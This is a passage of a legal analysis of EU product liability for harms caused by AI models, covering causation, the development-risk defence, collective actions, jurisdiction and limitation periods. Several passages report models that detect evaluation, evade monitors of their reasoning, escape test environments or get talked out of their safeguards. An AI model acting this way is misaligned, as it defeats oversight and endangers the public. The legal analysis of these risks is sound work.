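In the slow-harm case, nobody has a medically recognised illness, so the closed list of losses rules out compensation. Even if people had fallen ill, proving the cause would be a separate obstacle.

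Suppose that in a region of a million people, 1,000 normally develop a depressive illness each year. After several years of AI-generated falsehoods and abuse, the number rises to 1,300, and everyone accepts that defective models caused the increase. The models have made 300 people ill, but nobody can tell which 300, so the probability that they caused any one patient's illness is 300/1,300, or about 23%. Without better evidence about individuals, every claim fails, including those of the 300 people the models made ill.

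If the number had instead risen to 2,500, the probability that the models caused any one patient's illness would be 1,500/2,500, or 60%. All 2,500 might then have a claim, including the 1,000 who would have become ill anyway. The result changes when the models more than double the usual rate of illness, and gradual harm to a whole society may never come close to such an increase.

Causation is even harder to prove when several companies' models may be involved. Someone who spent years reading false stories online usually does not know which model wrote them, unlike someone who talked to a single chatbot. If three companies' models contributed equally and each patient's illness came from only one, even the 60% falls to 20% for each company. Joint liability does not solve this, because Article 12(1) applies only to companies that are already liable for the same damage.

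People also make decisions at every stage. One person asks a model for a false story, another publishes it, and thousands share it before it reaches the patient. Wendehorst and Duller's approach would help where the software itself steers people's behaviour, as a recommendation system does, but it excludes risks that come merely from the content displayed.

Neither of the Court's rulings solves the problem of proving that a defective AI model caused a particular person's illness. *Boston Scientific* allows a court to infer from the rest of a product's series that the product is defective, but not that it harmed a particular person. *Sanofi Pasteur* is about causation, but the evidence concerned one patient's medical history and the timing of his illness. Where an illness has many common causes and the exposure lasted for years, a defective model will seldom be the most plausible explanation.

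Under Article 10(3), a court could presume causation if it found that depression is typical of a defect that makes a chatbot manipulate its users. The developer would then try to rebut the presumption by using the same statistics to argue that 77% of the patients would have become ill without any chatbot. A patient with a long record of harmful conversations could answer with evidence about their own case, but someone who had only lived among people who believed false stories would have no such evidence.

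A country that accepted proportional liability could avoid this all-or-nothing result. Its courts would award each of the 1,300 patients about 23% of their loss, so the companies together would pay for roughly 300 illnesses. The Directive neither requires nor expressly forbids this.

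## The defence that the defect could not have been discovered

Victims who prove a defect, their damage and the causal link can still lose. Article 11(1)(e) exempts a company from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. It applies however many people a product injures, so it could defeat the claims of all 10,000 families in the attack case.

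The defence dates from the 1985 Directive. Wagner describes it as one of several concessions industry won in exchange for accepting a law that lawmakers presented as strict liability. Courts have rarely had to apply it. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation that studied the defence for the European Commission, found that its use in Europe was "still rather limited". Best (2002), in *A Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*, noted that until recently few European courts had considered it in detail.

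Victims who lose to this defence can rarely win a negligence claim instead, because a company is hardly careless for missing a defect that nobody could have found.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute allowed the defence if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission complained that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a company could win by showing it had taken its industry's standard precautions. The Court dismissed the complaint, partly because no British court had yet read the statute that way, but it explained how courts must interpret the defence.

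The company has to prove that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The law presumes that the company had this knowledge, so what it actually knew does not matter, and neither does its industry's usual practice. If a university group has published a technique for finding hidden behaviour in AI models, a ten-person start-up cannot defend itself by showing that it never read the paper or that no other start-up used the technique.

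The Court added the limit that the knowledge must have been accessible. The European Parliament and Council kept both parts of this test in recital 52, which refers to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible".

The Court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised it on the case, had argued that a single dissenting scientist's warning is enough to make a risk foreseeable. But he would not have blamed a European manufacturer for missing a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

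Most AI research appears online in English, so few published findings are inaccessible in this sense. Secret research is a bigger problem. In a 2001 judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, an English judge suggested that unpublished research held in a company's own laboratory might be the modern equivalent of Manchuria. If a rival developer has privately invented a better test, other companies could therefore argue they had no access to it.

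A company should not be able to use this defence if its own staff found the defect before the accident and kept it secret, because their finding shows that the defect could be discovered. The wording of recital 52 leaves a little doubt because it makes the company's actual knowledge irrelevant, but that wording is meant to stop companies from pleading ignorance.

### Rare failures and hidden ones

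A rare defect can still be discoverable. Suppose a model gives a lethal answer, at random, in one conversation in a million. The probability of seeing this at least once in *n* test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. A developer that ran 100,000 tests would probably miss the problem, since the probability of seeing it is about 10%, but with three million tests that probability rises to about 95%.

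The developer might reply that three million tests would have been too expensive. That is an argument about reasonable care, which the Court's reading of the defence largely excludes. Tesauro mentioned reasonableness only when discussing how information circulates. If known methods could have found the defect, the defence should fail.

The developer has a better argument if the failure never appears in tests. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it is in real use. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the failure, and the developer could argue that no existing method would have detected it. Victims would look for a different published method, such as a way of examining the model's internal workings, that would have detected the problem.

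The company must prove to the court that no method of discovering the defect existed anywhere, which is hard. The claimants need to present only one plausible method to cast doubt on the defence.

### When the clock stops

Under the 1985 Directive, courts judged this defence by what was known when the company put the product into circulation. The revised Directive refers to that time "or" the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. Wagner reads the revision as moving the relevant time to when the manufacturer loses control. This seems right, since the words about control would otherwise add almost nothing. A developer could argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, but Recital 52 mentions only the period of control.

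For a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, the period lasts as long as the developer can update the model. Suppose a developer starts selling one in January 2027. In June 2028, researchers publish a previously unknown way around its safeguards, and in August the attacker uses it. The defence should fail, although nobody could have found the weakness when the model went on sale. If the attack had happened in May 2028, before anyone knew of the weakness, the defence might have succeeded.

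Read literally, the rule also counts knowledge gained after the damage, if the developer still controls the model. Developers usually still control a hosted model after a disaster, and the disaster itself may reveal the defect, so on this reading the defence could almost never succeed for hosted models. Courts will probably disregard anything learned after the damage, because a company could not have used that knowledge to prevent it. But the text does not include that limit, and claimants are likely to point this out.

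The defence applies differently to a series of accidents. If an agent cuts off the power in one city and then in another a month later, the developer might have a defence against claims from the first city's residents but not from the second's.

Developers of open-weight models may have an easier defence. They can publish a corrected version, but they cannot replace the copies that people have already downloaded. If their control ended on release, the court would consider only what people knew on that day. Victims would answer that Article 4(5) requires only the ability to *supply* updates, and that a developer can supply one even if nobody installs it. If courts side with the developers, these companies will be more likely to avoid liability for a dangerous mistake because they are less able to correct it.

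### Defects that arise after release

Article 11(2) removes only the defence that a defect arose after the sale (Article 11(1)(c)). A software maker that still controls its product can therefore use the development-risk defence.

Suppose the developer in the outage case updates its agent in March 2028, and the update contains the flaw that later shuts down the grid. The developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent it sold in 2027 was safe, but it can still try to prove that nobody could have found the flaw in the update.

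The same goes for missing updates, because nobody could have fixed a vulnerability that was impossible to know about. In practice, Article 11(2) therefore takes an easy defence away from software makers, who can still try to prove a difficult one.

### Infected blood and exploding bottles

Developers will often know that their models sometimes fail but be unable to predict when. Courts have dealt with similar problems in cases about physical products.

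In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), 114 people sued after blood transfusions infected them with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, and about one bag in a hundred did. But for most of the period nobody could tell which bags were infected, because scientists had not yet identified the virus or had no test for it. The blood authorities argued that the defence should protect a producer that cannot find the defect in the particular product.

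Mr Justice Burton disagreed. He held that the defence protects producers against unknown risks, and that a producer that knows of a risk and continues to supply the product does so at its own risk. The authorities' duty to supply hospitals with blood made no difference. He accepted that a faulty item could qualify for the defence once, when the problem first appeared, but not after information about it became accessible.

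The British government did not appeal, as a minister told the House of Lords (2001), so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The ruling never bound courts in other countries, but it remains one of the most thorough discussions of the defence. Burton based it on the 1985 Directive, not on the wording of the British statute.

He also discussed a German case from 1995, in which a bottle of mineral water exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler had used the latest technology and inspected its bottles seven times. The German Federal Court of Justice held that the bottle was defective and rejected the defence. Some lawyers took the ruling to mean that the defence can never cover a single faulty item from an otherwise sound production line. Burton thought that went too far, because even a fault of this kind may be unknown the first time it occurs.

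An Amsterdam court reached a different result in 1999. A patient had received blood infected with HIV from a donor who had caught the virus too recently for the screening test to detect it. The blood service put the risk at one in a million. The court held that the blood was defective, because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but it allowed the development-risk defence, so the patient lost. Burton would presumably have decided for the patient, because the risk was known in general and only the infection in that donation was undetectable.

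The English and German rulings seem more persuasive than the Dutch one. A producer that knows some of its products will injure people can decide whether to sell them and can set aside money for the victims, even if it cannot identify the dangerous ones. The Dutch ruling also came from a court of first instance. But the Court of Justice has never settled the question, so a developer could still ask a national court to follow the Dutch ruling.

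### How exactly the risk must be known

These cases do not apply perfectly to AI. The blood authorities knew exactly what the danger was but could not detect it in a given bag. An AI developer may know that some models deceive their users without knowing that its own model does. All copies of a model are also identical, so one copy cannot be defective while the others are safe. The closest equivalent to a bag of blood is perhaps a single conversation. A developer that knows its model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 100,000, but cannot predict which one, is in much the same position as the blood authorities.

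In harder cases, the result will depend on how broadly the court describes the defect. Every developer has known for years that a model could behave dangerously, but if the court describes the defect as explaining a particular weapon in response to a particular sequence of 40 messages, hardly anyone could have known about it in advance.

The knowledge needed to defeat this defence should be neither very general nor very specific. Everyone knows that a new medicine may have unknown side effects. If such general knowledge were enough, no drug company could ever use the defence, and Article 11(1)(e) would serve no purpose for one of the products it fits best. If only knowledge of the exact accident counted, almost any company could succeed, because every accident is unique when described in enough detail.

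A sensible middle course is to ask whether people knew of this *kind* of failure in this kind of product, in enough detail for a developer to look for it or guard against it. In the attack case with a hosted model, this test might give the following results.

| What people knew before the attack | The developer's chance of using the defence |
|---|---|
| New technologies can fail in unexpected ways | Good |
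| Users can talk AI models out of their safeguards | Poor |
| This model sometimes gives dangerous help, unpredictably | Very poor |
| The exact method the attacker used | None |

The second row is the most debatable. A developer could argue that it knew about such tricks in general and tested for all the known ones, but was defeated by a completely new one. Under Burton's approach this argument should fail, because the developer knew that some tricks would get through. If the court found that the model was not defective, the developer would not need the defence.

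Victims will also rely on recital 32, which concerns manufacturers' liability for unexpected behaviour. If it is read broadly, a company could not escape liability by arguing that the behaviour was unexpected, which would rule out the defence for most advanced AI.

That reading probably goes too far. Recital 32 explains how courts should assess defects under Article 7 and does not mention the defences. Article 11(1)(e) contains no exception for software or AI, and a recital cannot add one. If lawmakers had wanted such an exception, they could have put it in Article 11(2), where they dealt with software expressly.

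The recital still helps victims, because it supports describing the defect as a design that allows dangerous behaviour to develop. A developer usually knows that its model can develop such behaviour, even if it cannot predict what the model will do. In the outage case, the claimants would say that the defect was giving control of a power grid to an agent that behaved unpredictably and could not be reliably stopped. On that description, it hardly matters that nobody foresaw the particular command that caused the blackout.

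### What developers and evaluators already know

AI developers publish many of their models' known faults in *system cards*, the reports on testing and risks that accompany a new release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported increased signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

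The independent evaluator METR has also described the limits of current testing. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

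The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 made another kind of failure public, the escape from a test environment. If the company in the escaped-model case first used its model in 2027, it could therefore hardly claim that nobody knew a model could escape. It might have a defence if the model escaped in a new way, such as by exploiting a type of hardware flaw that no researcher had described. Even then, victims would answer that the defect was inadequate containment, and that the need for containment was well known.

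The defence seems more likely to succeed when several systems interact. Suppose two companies' payment agents each pass every test, but their interaction freezes bank transfers across Europe. If nobody had described anything similar, each company could argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Victims would cite Article 7(2)(d), which requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products, but that wording does not cover effects that nobody could foresee.

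### Whether candour helps or hurts the defence

A developer could cite METR's review in its defence, arguing that if specialists doubted that the available methods would detect a higher risk, then perhaps no method could have revealed the defect. A court that followed the Amsterdam ruling might accept this argument.

Under Burton's approach, the same review would hurt the developer, because it shows that people knew models might be misaligned in ways that tests would miss. A company that sells a model in those circumstances has accepted a known risk. Burton's approach is better if the review warned of the kind of failure that later occurred. A general admission that "our tests are imperfect" should count for much less, since it is true of every product.

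Publishing the risks is also unlikely to lower the standard of safety that the model has to meet. Burton accepted that a product might not be defective if the public fully knows of a risk and accepts it. But in the hepatitis case he held that the doctors' knowledge of the risk did not reduce what patients, who were unaware of it, were entitled to expect. Most readers of system cards are likewise specialists, whose knowledge can defeat the development-risk defence without changing what the public is entitled to expect. The people killed in the attack case had also not agreed to any risk.

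This gives a single developer little reason to publish less, because the test is objective. If one laboratory reports that its models recognise when they are being tested, the finding counts against every developer of similar models, including those that published nothing. A court can also order a company to disclose its unpublished test results. Developers would benefit more if the whole industry stopped publishing, but academics and independent evaluators would still report what they found.

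### Countries that exclude the defence

The 1985 Directive let member states choose whether to allow the defence. The European Commission (2000) listed this option and two others in a report on the old law. Member states could also include unprocessed farm products, and could cap compensation at no less than 70 million euros for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The new Directive covers farm products in every member state and forbids caps, so only the option on the defence remains.

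Sources disagree about how many member states have excluded the defence. Wagner writes that a majority have, with France, Spain and Germany as notable exceptions. Burton named only Luxembourg and Finland in 2001. The Union has gained members since then, but Wagner's count still looks too high. Some countries have excluded the defence only for certain products. The French Civil Code excludes it for products derived from the human body, such as blood, and Spanish consumer law excludes it for medicines and food. Neither exclusion would help people harmed by an AI model.

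Article 18(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) lets member states keep their existing exclusions of this defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. The article does not specify what happens if a state misses the deadline.

A country that keeps a general exclusion of the defence should be able to apply it to AI, because the exclusion always covered every product and the definition of a product now includes software. A developer might object that extending the old rule to software amends it, and that Article 18(3) allows amended rules only for specific categories of products. The better view is that widening the definition of a product does not amend the national rule.

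### Could a state exclude the defence for AI?

States can also introduce new exclusions, but each must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest such as public security or public health, and be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for its purpose and goes no further than necessary.

An exclusion for all software would probably be too broad. Even "AI systems" is a wide category that includes both spam filters and agents that run power grids. A government would do better to limit the exclusion to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act already defines, or to AI systems that control essential services. Public security is an obvious justification for either, because lawmakers have already recognised that these products can cause large-scale harm.

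The main dispute would be about proportionality. Developers would argue that liability cannot make a company prevent something that nobody could discover, so excluding the defence would raise costs without making anyone safer. They might add that companies would withhold their best models from a small country that excluded it.

The government could answer that liability affects more than the final safety check. A company that must pay for unknown defects has a reason to spend more on finding them, to release a model gradually, or to keep it away from power grids until people understand it better. The exclusion would also help compensate victims, and the Directive accepts that some states may find the defence too harsh on victims (recital 59). These are good arguments for a narrow exclusion, and French and Spanish rules already single out products whose hidden dangers can harm many people.

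The procedure is fairly quick. The government must send its proposal and reasons to the Commission and wait six months, or less if the Commission gives its non-binding opinion sooner. A government that notified a proposal on 1 February 2027 could adopt it by the beginning of August, if its parliament was ready.

Such an exclusion would be a much smaller change than the strict liability regime that Bertolini advocates for high-risk AI, because victims would still have to prove a defect and a causal link. But if a court found that nobody could have discovered the flaw behind the attack, the Directive would require the developer to compensate only those families whose claims fell under the law of a state with the exclusion. A government that adopted the exclusion after the attack would probably be too late to help the other families, since courts are reluctant to apply new liabilities to past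 events.

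## Who can sue, in which court and together with whom

The Directive sets out who has a right to compensation. Other EU laws and national procedure determine which country's law governs a claim, which court hears it and whether victims can sue together.

### A right for human beings only

Article 5(1) gives the right to compensation to "any natural person", meaning any human being, who suffers damage from a defective product. Companies, municipalities and states have no such right, however large their losses. In the outage case, a city could not claim the cost of opening emergency shelters, and a supermarket chain could not claim for ruined freezers.

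An association cannot claim for damage to a public interest either. In the slow-harm case, a foundation that defends press freedom would need to act on behalf of particular people who had suffered a type of damage that the Directive lists, and there are no such people.

According to Wagner, lawmakers rejected a suggestion that the directive also protect businesses and professionals, although both can sue under ordinary product liability law in the member states and elsewhere.

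### Heirs, insurers and claims companies

Under Article 5(2)(a), anyone who has taken over a victim's right by law or by contract, such as an heir, can also bring the claim. Insurers and social security funds may matter more after a disaster, because when they pay for a victim's treatment, the victim's claim often passes to them through *subrogation*.

If treating the 50,000 people injured in the attack case costs an average of 40,000 euros each, and health insurers pay all of it, the insurers could claim 2 billion euros from the developer even if no patient goes to court. They also have lawyers, medical records and enough money to wait years for a judgment. Health insurers, not patients, brought the *Boston Scientific* case.

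An insurer acquires only the right that the victim had. The supermarket had no right to compensation under the Directive, so the company that insured its freezers cannot use the Directive to recover what it paid.

The reference to contracts probably also allows victims to assign their claims to a company that sues for thousands of people and keeps a share of the proceeds. Claimants have used this method in European cartel cases, though some national laws restrict it.

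### How a representative action works

Article 5(2)(b) also allows someone to claim on behalf of victims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to offer at least one procedure in which a recognised body sues on behalf of many consumers.

The Representative Actions Directive applies to infringements of listed EU laws. The list originally named the 1985 Directive, and Article 21 of the revised Directive makes references to it count as references to the revised one. Cooley's *The Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's guide, also treats the revised Directive as covered. Selling a defective product should count as an infringement, because listing the Directive would otherwise serve no purpose. A developer might still object that a sale infringes nothing, since the Directive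 only requires compensation.

An action for compensation has five main steps:

1. A member state designates a *qualified entity*, usually a consumer organisation or a public body. To sue in another member state, the entity must be a non-profit with at least 12 months of public activity in consumer protection. A victims' group founded after the attack would not qualify at first, but a state can designate it for a single action in its own courts.
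2. The entity files the claim and describes the group and the questions of fact and law. It does not have to name every victim.
3. The court checks whether the case is suitable for a representative action.
4. Consumers join or leave the action under national rules.
5. The court gives judgment or approves a settlement. If the action succeeds, consumers can collect their compensation without a further lawsuit.

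Victims give up some control because the entity is the claimant, so they cannot individually request evidence or appeal against the court's procedural decisions. However, Article 18 of the Representative Actions Directive provides for disclosure orders against third parties, while the revised Directive's rule covers only the opposing party. In the attack case, the entity could ask for records from the cloud company that hosted the model.

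A qualified entity can also seek an injunction without proving that anyone suffered a loss. The list of covered laws now includes the AI Act. In the slow-harm case, a consumer organisation might therefore get a court to stop a developer's breach of that Act, although nobody would receive compensation.

### Opting in, opting out and paying for the action

Member states can choose an *opt-in* system, in which the action covers only people who sign up, or an *opt-out* system, in which it covers everyone in the group who does not leave. They can also combine the two.

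The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most when each person's loss is small. If only 5% of the households in the outage case signed up, their combined claim would shrink from 500 million euros to 25 million. A family with a claim of 300,000 euros for a death has a much stronger reason to sign up, so an opt-in system is less of an obstacle in the attack case.

France kept its opt-in system when it reformed its law in April 2025, according to Houthoff's *Class Action Survey Update Belgium France Germany* (2026). Whatever system a country chooses, Article 9(3) of the Representative Actions Directive requires consumers who live elsewhere to opt in. But BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from the federation of European consumer organisations, describes a Dutch investment fraud case with around 700 victims. In July 2026 the court included about 161 people from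 Belgium unless they opted out. This is hard to reconcile with Article 9(3), unless the case ran under purely national rules, which that directive permits.

The losing side pays the winner's legal costs. Individual consumers normally pay nothing, apart from a modest entry fee where national law allows one. A consumer organisation that sued a large AI developer and lost could face a ruinous bill, so it may need an outside investor to cover the costs in return for a share of the proceeds. Whether such funding is allowed depends on national law. The investor must not compete with the defendant, so a rival AI company could not finance the action in the attack case. In Ireland, a ban on third-party funding, high court costs and a lack of state funding are major barriers, according to BEUC's *Collective redress two years on* (2024).

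### Victims who are not consumers

The Representative Actions Directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. It therefore covers fewer people than the revised Product Liability Directive.

The difference could be large if the attack happened on a weekday. A tourist on a train is a consumer, but the train driver and the paramedics who respond may not be. If 40% of the 60,000 victims were at work, 24,000 people might need another way to sue. The train driver could argue that an employee has no business of her own and that recital 14 is aimed at traders. That argument is reasonable for employees, but it does not help a self-employed taxi driver waiting outside the station.

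National law can be more generous. Germany treats businesses with fewer than ten employees and a low turnover as consumers for this purpose, so the taxi driver could join an action there.

Some states have also extended their procedures to laws that are not on the EU list. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2025) names nine, including Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Depending on the national rules, a qualified entity in these states may be able to combine a claim under the Directive with one for negligence. In a state that has kept to the list, victims might need a second lawsuit for negligence.

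### The record so far

Member states do not have to report their first figures on representative actions until June 2027, so there is no official count. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, found in November that claimants had brought only a limited number of these actions under the new rules. The early cases BEUC listed in 2024 concerned matters such as energy prices, televisions and music subscriptions, and all were still pending.

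CMS's *European Class Action Report 2025* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes older national procedures and the United Kingdom. It counted 97 collective claims filed in 2024, of which about nine (9%) concerned product liability or personal injury.

Some collective claims lead to payment. Volkswagen agreed to pay 50 million euros to settle an Italian action for about 60,000 car owners, or roughly 830 euros each. The attack case involves as many people, but injuries vary much more than car owners' losses.

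A case against the Dutch company Philips is a closer comparison. *Philips face EU class-action over toxic foam in respirators* (Fortuna, 2024) reported that the action sought at least 70,000 euros for each of more than 1.2 million users of breathing devices, which would come to at least 84 billion euros. On 12 December 2025 a Milan court declared the action inadmissible because the users' claims were not similar enough, as Gen Re's *When damages are not comparable* explains. The appeal court upheld that decision, according to Leaders League's *Milan Court of Appeal confirms inadmissibility of class action against Philips Group* (2026).

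By contrast, the Turin appeal court found that claims by car owners whom the manufacturer had told to stop driving their cars were similar enough to proceed together, according to White & Case's *Class actions & representative actions in Italy*. HLC's *Important class action rulings in life sciences* reports that Germany's new procedure has had little effect on health cases because the harm differs so much from patient to patient.

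The victims in the attack case would also have very different injuries, but the hardest questions would be the same for all of them: whether the model was defective, whether its help made the attack possible and whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A court could decide these questions once and set each person's compensation later. The Representative Actions Directive allows states to keep procedures of this kind. This seems the most sensible way to handle a mass injury, though the Milan rulings suggest that some courts would disagree.

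Individual claims have also been rare. The Commission's 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Directive identified 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year across the Union. The true number was higher, because the databases were incomplete and many disputes never reached a court. Even so, the attack case would produce about 75 times as many claims as the evaluation found for all 17 years.

### Which court can hear the case

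The Brussels I Regulation lets victims sue a company based in the Union either in its home country or where the harmful event occurred, which includes the place of injury. The home courts of an importer or authorised representative could therefore hear the claims of victims from every member state.

If the developer is based outside the Union, the Regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction to national law. It makes an exception for consumer contracts, so someone injured by a chatbot they subscribe to can probably sue an American developer in the courts where they live. The victims in the attack case had no contract with the developer and would have to rely on national rules to establish jurisdiction.

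National rules on jurisdiction usually favour people with physical injuries. German courts, for example, can hear a claim from someone injured in Germany, while French law lets people who live in France sue foreign companies there even if the injury happened abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) warns that jurisdiction over cross-border AI harm is uncertain, citing an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation. Jurisdiction is less uncertain for someone poisoned at a railway station in Lyon, because there is little doubt about where the injury happened.

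It is harder to bring victims from different countries before one court. The Brussels I Regulation has no special rules for collective actions. In a case against Apple, the EU Court of Justice allowed a single Dutch court to hear claims for users of the Dutch App Store, wherever in the Netherlands they lived. Loyens & Loeff's *Class action proceedings against Apple in the Netherlands* argues that this depended on the store's focus on the Dutch market, and that other cross-border claims will often still be split by where each user lives.

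The Commission considers the Regulation's reach over foreign defendants insufficient, as Linklaters' *EU Commission's report released* notes, and has acknowledged that collective claimants usually have to go to more than one court. On 1 September 2026 it opened a public consultation on reform, with a deadline of 24 November. BEUC's *Upgrading EU Private International Law for effective collective redress* (2025) calls for the Regulation to identify a competent court for actions over cross-border mass harm.

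### Which country's law applies

A German court does not always apply German law. Article 5 of the Rome II Regulation sets out three options for product liability, and the court uses the first one that fits:

1. the law of the country where the victim lived at the time of the damage, if the product was on sale there
2. the law of the country where someone acquired the product, if it was on sale there
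3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on sale there

If the developer could not reasonably foresee sales of this type of product in the country concerned, the law of the developer's country applies instead. Courts can also apply the law of another country if the case is manifestly more closely connected with it.

For a model sold throughout the Union, the first option nearly always determines which law applies. If a Polish tourist and a Berlin resident were injured in the same incident in Berlin, the tourist would claim under Polish law and the resident under German law. Their compensation for pain and suffering and the developer's defences could therefore differ.

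(Denmark does not take part in Rome II. Seven other member states, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, apply a 1973 Hague convention instead. For people injured in the country where they live, it usually leads to the same law.)

The rules work less well if the model was never on sale where the victims live. Suppose a developer withholds its model from Portugal but sells it in Spain, and an attacker buys access in Madrid and strikes Lisbon. The first and third options fail for people living in Lisbon. The second leads to Spanish law, but only if "acquired" includes a purchase by the attacker, which the Regulation leaves unclear. Otherwise, the court would probably fall back on the Regulation's general rule and apply the law of the place of damage, which is Portuguese law. Both countries have to apply the Directive, so the victims should have a claim under it either way.

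If the developer sold the model only in the United States and the attacker bought it there, the law of an American state may apply under the second option. The victims might have a good claim under that law but would have none under the Directive.

In the escaped-model case, the model was not on sale anywhere, so none of the three options fits. The court would probably again apply the law of the place of damage. If the company had used the model commercially in Sweden, victims in Lisbon could therefore rely on Portugal's version of the Directive.

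### Enforcing a judgment in the United States

If the developer has too few assets in Europe, the victims must seek to enforce their judgment in the developer's home country. The EU and the United States have no treaty in force on recognising each other's civil judgments, so state law applies in the United States. California, where several leading AI developers are based, has adopted a uniform statute under which courts generally recognise final foreign money judgments without retrying the case.

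The court must, however, refuse to recognise the judgment if the foreign legal system lacks impartial courts or fair procedures, or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. It can also refuse on other grounds, such as fraud or a conflict with public policy. The statute's exclusion of fines and penalties does not apply to compensation for injuries.

The developer is most likely to dispute jurisdiction. American courts expect a real connection between the defendant and the country where the victims sued. A developer that sold its model to customers in Germany has such a connection if the model then injured people there. A judgment based only on the victim's residence in France would be much weaker. A company whose unreleased model escaped from Oregon could also argue that it did no relevant business in the victims' country.

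Victims could instead sue from the start in California, where lawyers often work for a share of the award. The developer might then ask the court to dismiss the case because the victims and most of the witnesses are in Europe. The court would choose the applicable law under California's rules, not under Rome II.

### The attack case in four countries

Suppose the attacker strikes railway stations in four countries in 2028, killing or injuring 60,000 people, each a resident of the country where they were attacked. The developer is based in California and has an authorised representative in Dublin. It first marketed the model in 2027 and sold it throughout the Union. Suppose also that the collective procedures have not changed since autumn 2026.

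| Country | Victims | Collective procedure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24,000 | Opt-in | Injuries differ from person to person |
| France | 18,000 | Opt-in | The reformed law is still new |
| Italy | 12,000 | Opt-in | The Milan courts require very similar claims |
| Spain | 6,000 | None that meets the EU rules | Parliament has not passed the necessary law |

BEUC reported in September that Spain was the only member state that had not yet transposed the Representative Actions Directive. Spain's parliament had postponed the deadline for amendments 53 times.

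The Irish courts could hear the claims of all 60,000 victims against the representative. But every victim would have to opt in because none of them lives in Ireland, the judges would have to apply the laws of four countries, and the case would be hard to fund. The representative might also have very little money. Most victims would probably do better to sue the developer in their own countries.

If 60% of the 24,000 German victims or their families joined a representative action in Germany, it would cover 14,400 victims. The other 9,600 would have to sue separately or go without compensation. Meanwhile, health insurers could pursue their own claims for the cost of treatment.

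Under Article 15 of the Representative Actions Directive, either side could use a final judgment from one of the four countries as evidence in the other three. A German ruling against the developer, for example, could support claims in France and Spain, though it would not bind judges there. Both sides would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on the first trial.

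## Time limits for claims

Victims who wait to see how the first trial ends may lose their own claims. They must sue within three years of learning what happened (the limitation period) and, usually, within 10 years of the company first marketing or using the product (the expiry period).

### Three years from knowledge

The three years under Article 16 start once a claimant knows of the damage, the defect and the liable company. In the attack case, claimants could learn of these at different times. Suppose the attack happens in June 2028. Survivors know about their injuries at once, but the police do not name the model until January 2030, and a public inquiry finds a serious flaw in its safeguards in September 2031. The three years would then probably run until September 2034. The developer would argue that they started in January 2030, on the ground that anyone who heard that a model had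 helped to plan a mass killing should have realised it was defective. That argument would be stronger if the police had also published the conversations.

Each victim has a separate deadline. A victim may also have a separate deadline for each defendant, because Article 16 refers to the identity of "the relevant economic operator". A family that could not have known about the developer's authorised representative until 2033 might have until 2036 to sue the representative, even if its time to sue the developer had run out.

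The limitation period depends on what the injured person knew. This test makes little sense when that person died instantly, so courts will presumably consider what the heirs knew instead.

National law determines what pauses or restarts the three-year period. The Representative Actions Directive requires member states to suspend or interrupt the period for consumers covered by a pending action for compensation. Victims who were at work during the attack may not be consumers, so they would have to file their own claims in time unless national law has a similar rule for them.

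### Illnesses that get worse

Some injuries develop over years, and a victim may want to wait to sue until the full damage is clear. The EU Court of Justice ruled against this in March 2026 in a second *Sanofi Pasteur* case (C-338/24), which is unrelated to the hepatitis B claim it decided in 2017.

The claimant, known as LF, received a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio on 20 March 2003. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) recounts that she reported symptoms from 2004 and that examinations in 2008 revealed a muscle disease, macrophagic myofasciitis. An expert procedure concluded in 2016 that a causal link with the vaccine could not be established. She sued in June 2020, and the lower courts held that she was too late. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, disagreed, holding that the three-year limitation period could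 not begin while her illness was still developing.

The appeal court in Rouen then asked the Court of Justice when the period starts and whether the 10-year limit is valid. Advocate General Medina, the Court's adviser in the case, sided with the claimant on both points. According to the Court's press release, *Liability for Vaccines* (CJEU, 2025), she thought time should run from the day the illness stabilises. She also thought that applying the 10-year limit unconditionally to progressive injuries breached the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Tulibacka (2025) expected a major shift in product liability if the Court agreed.

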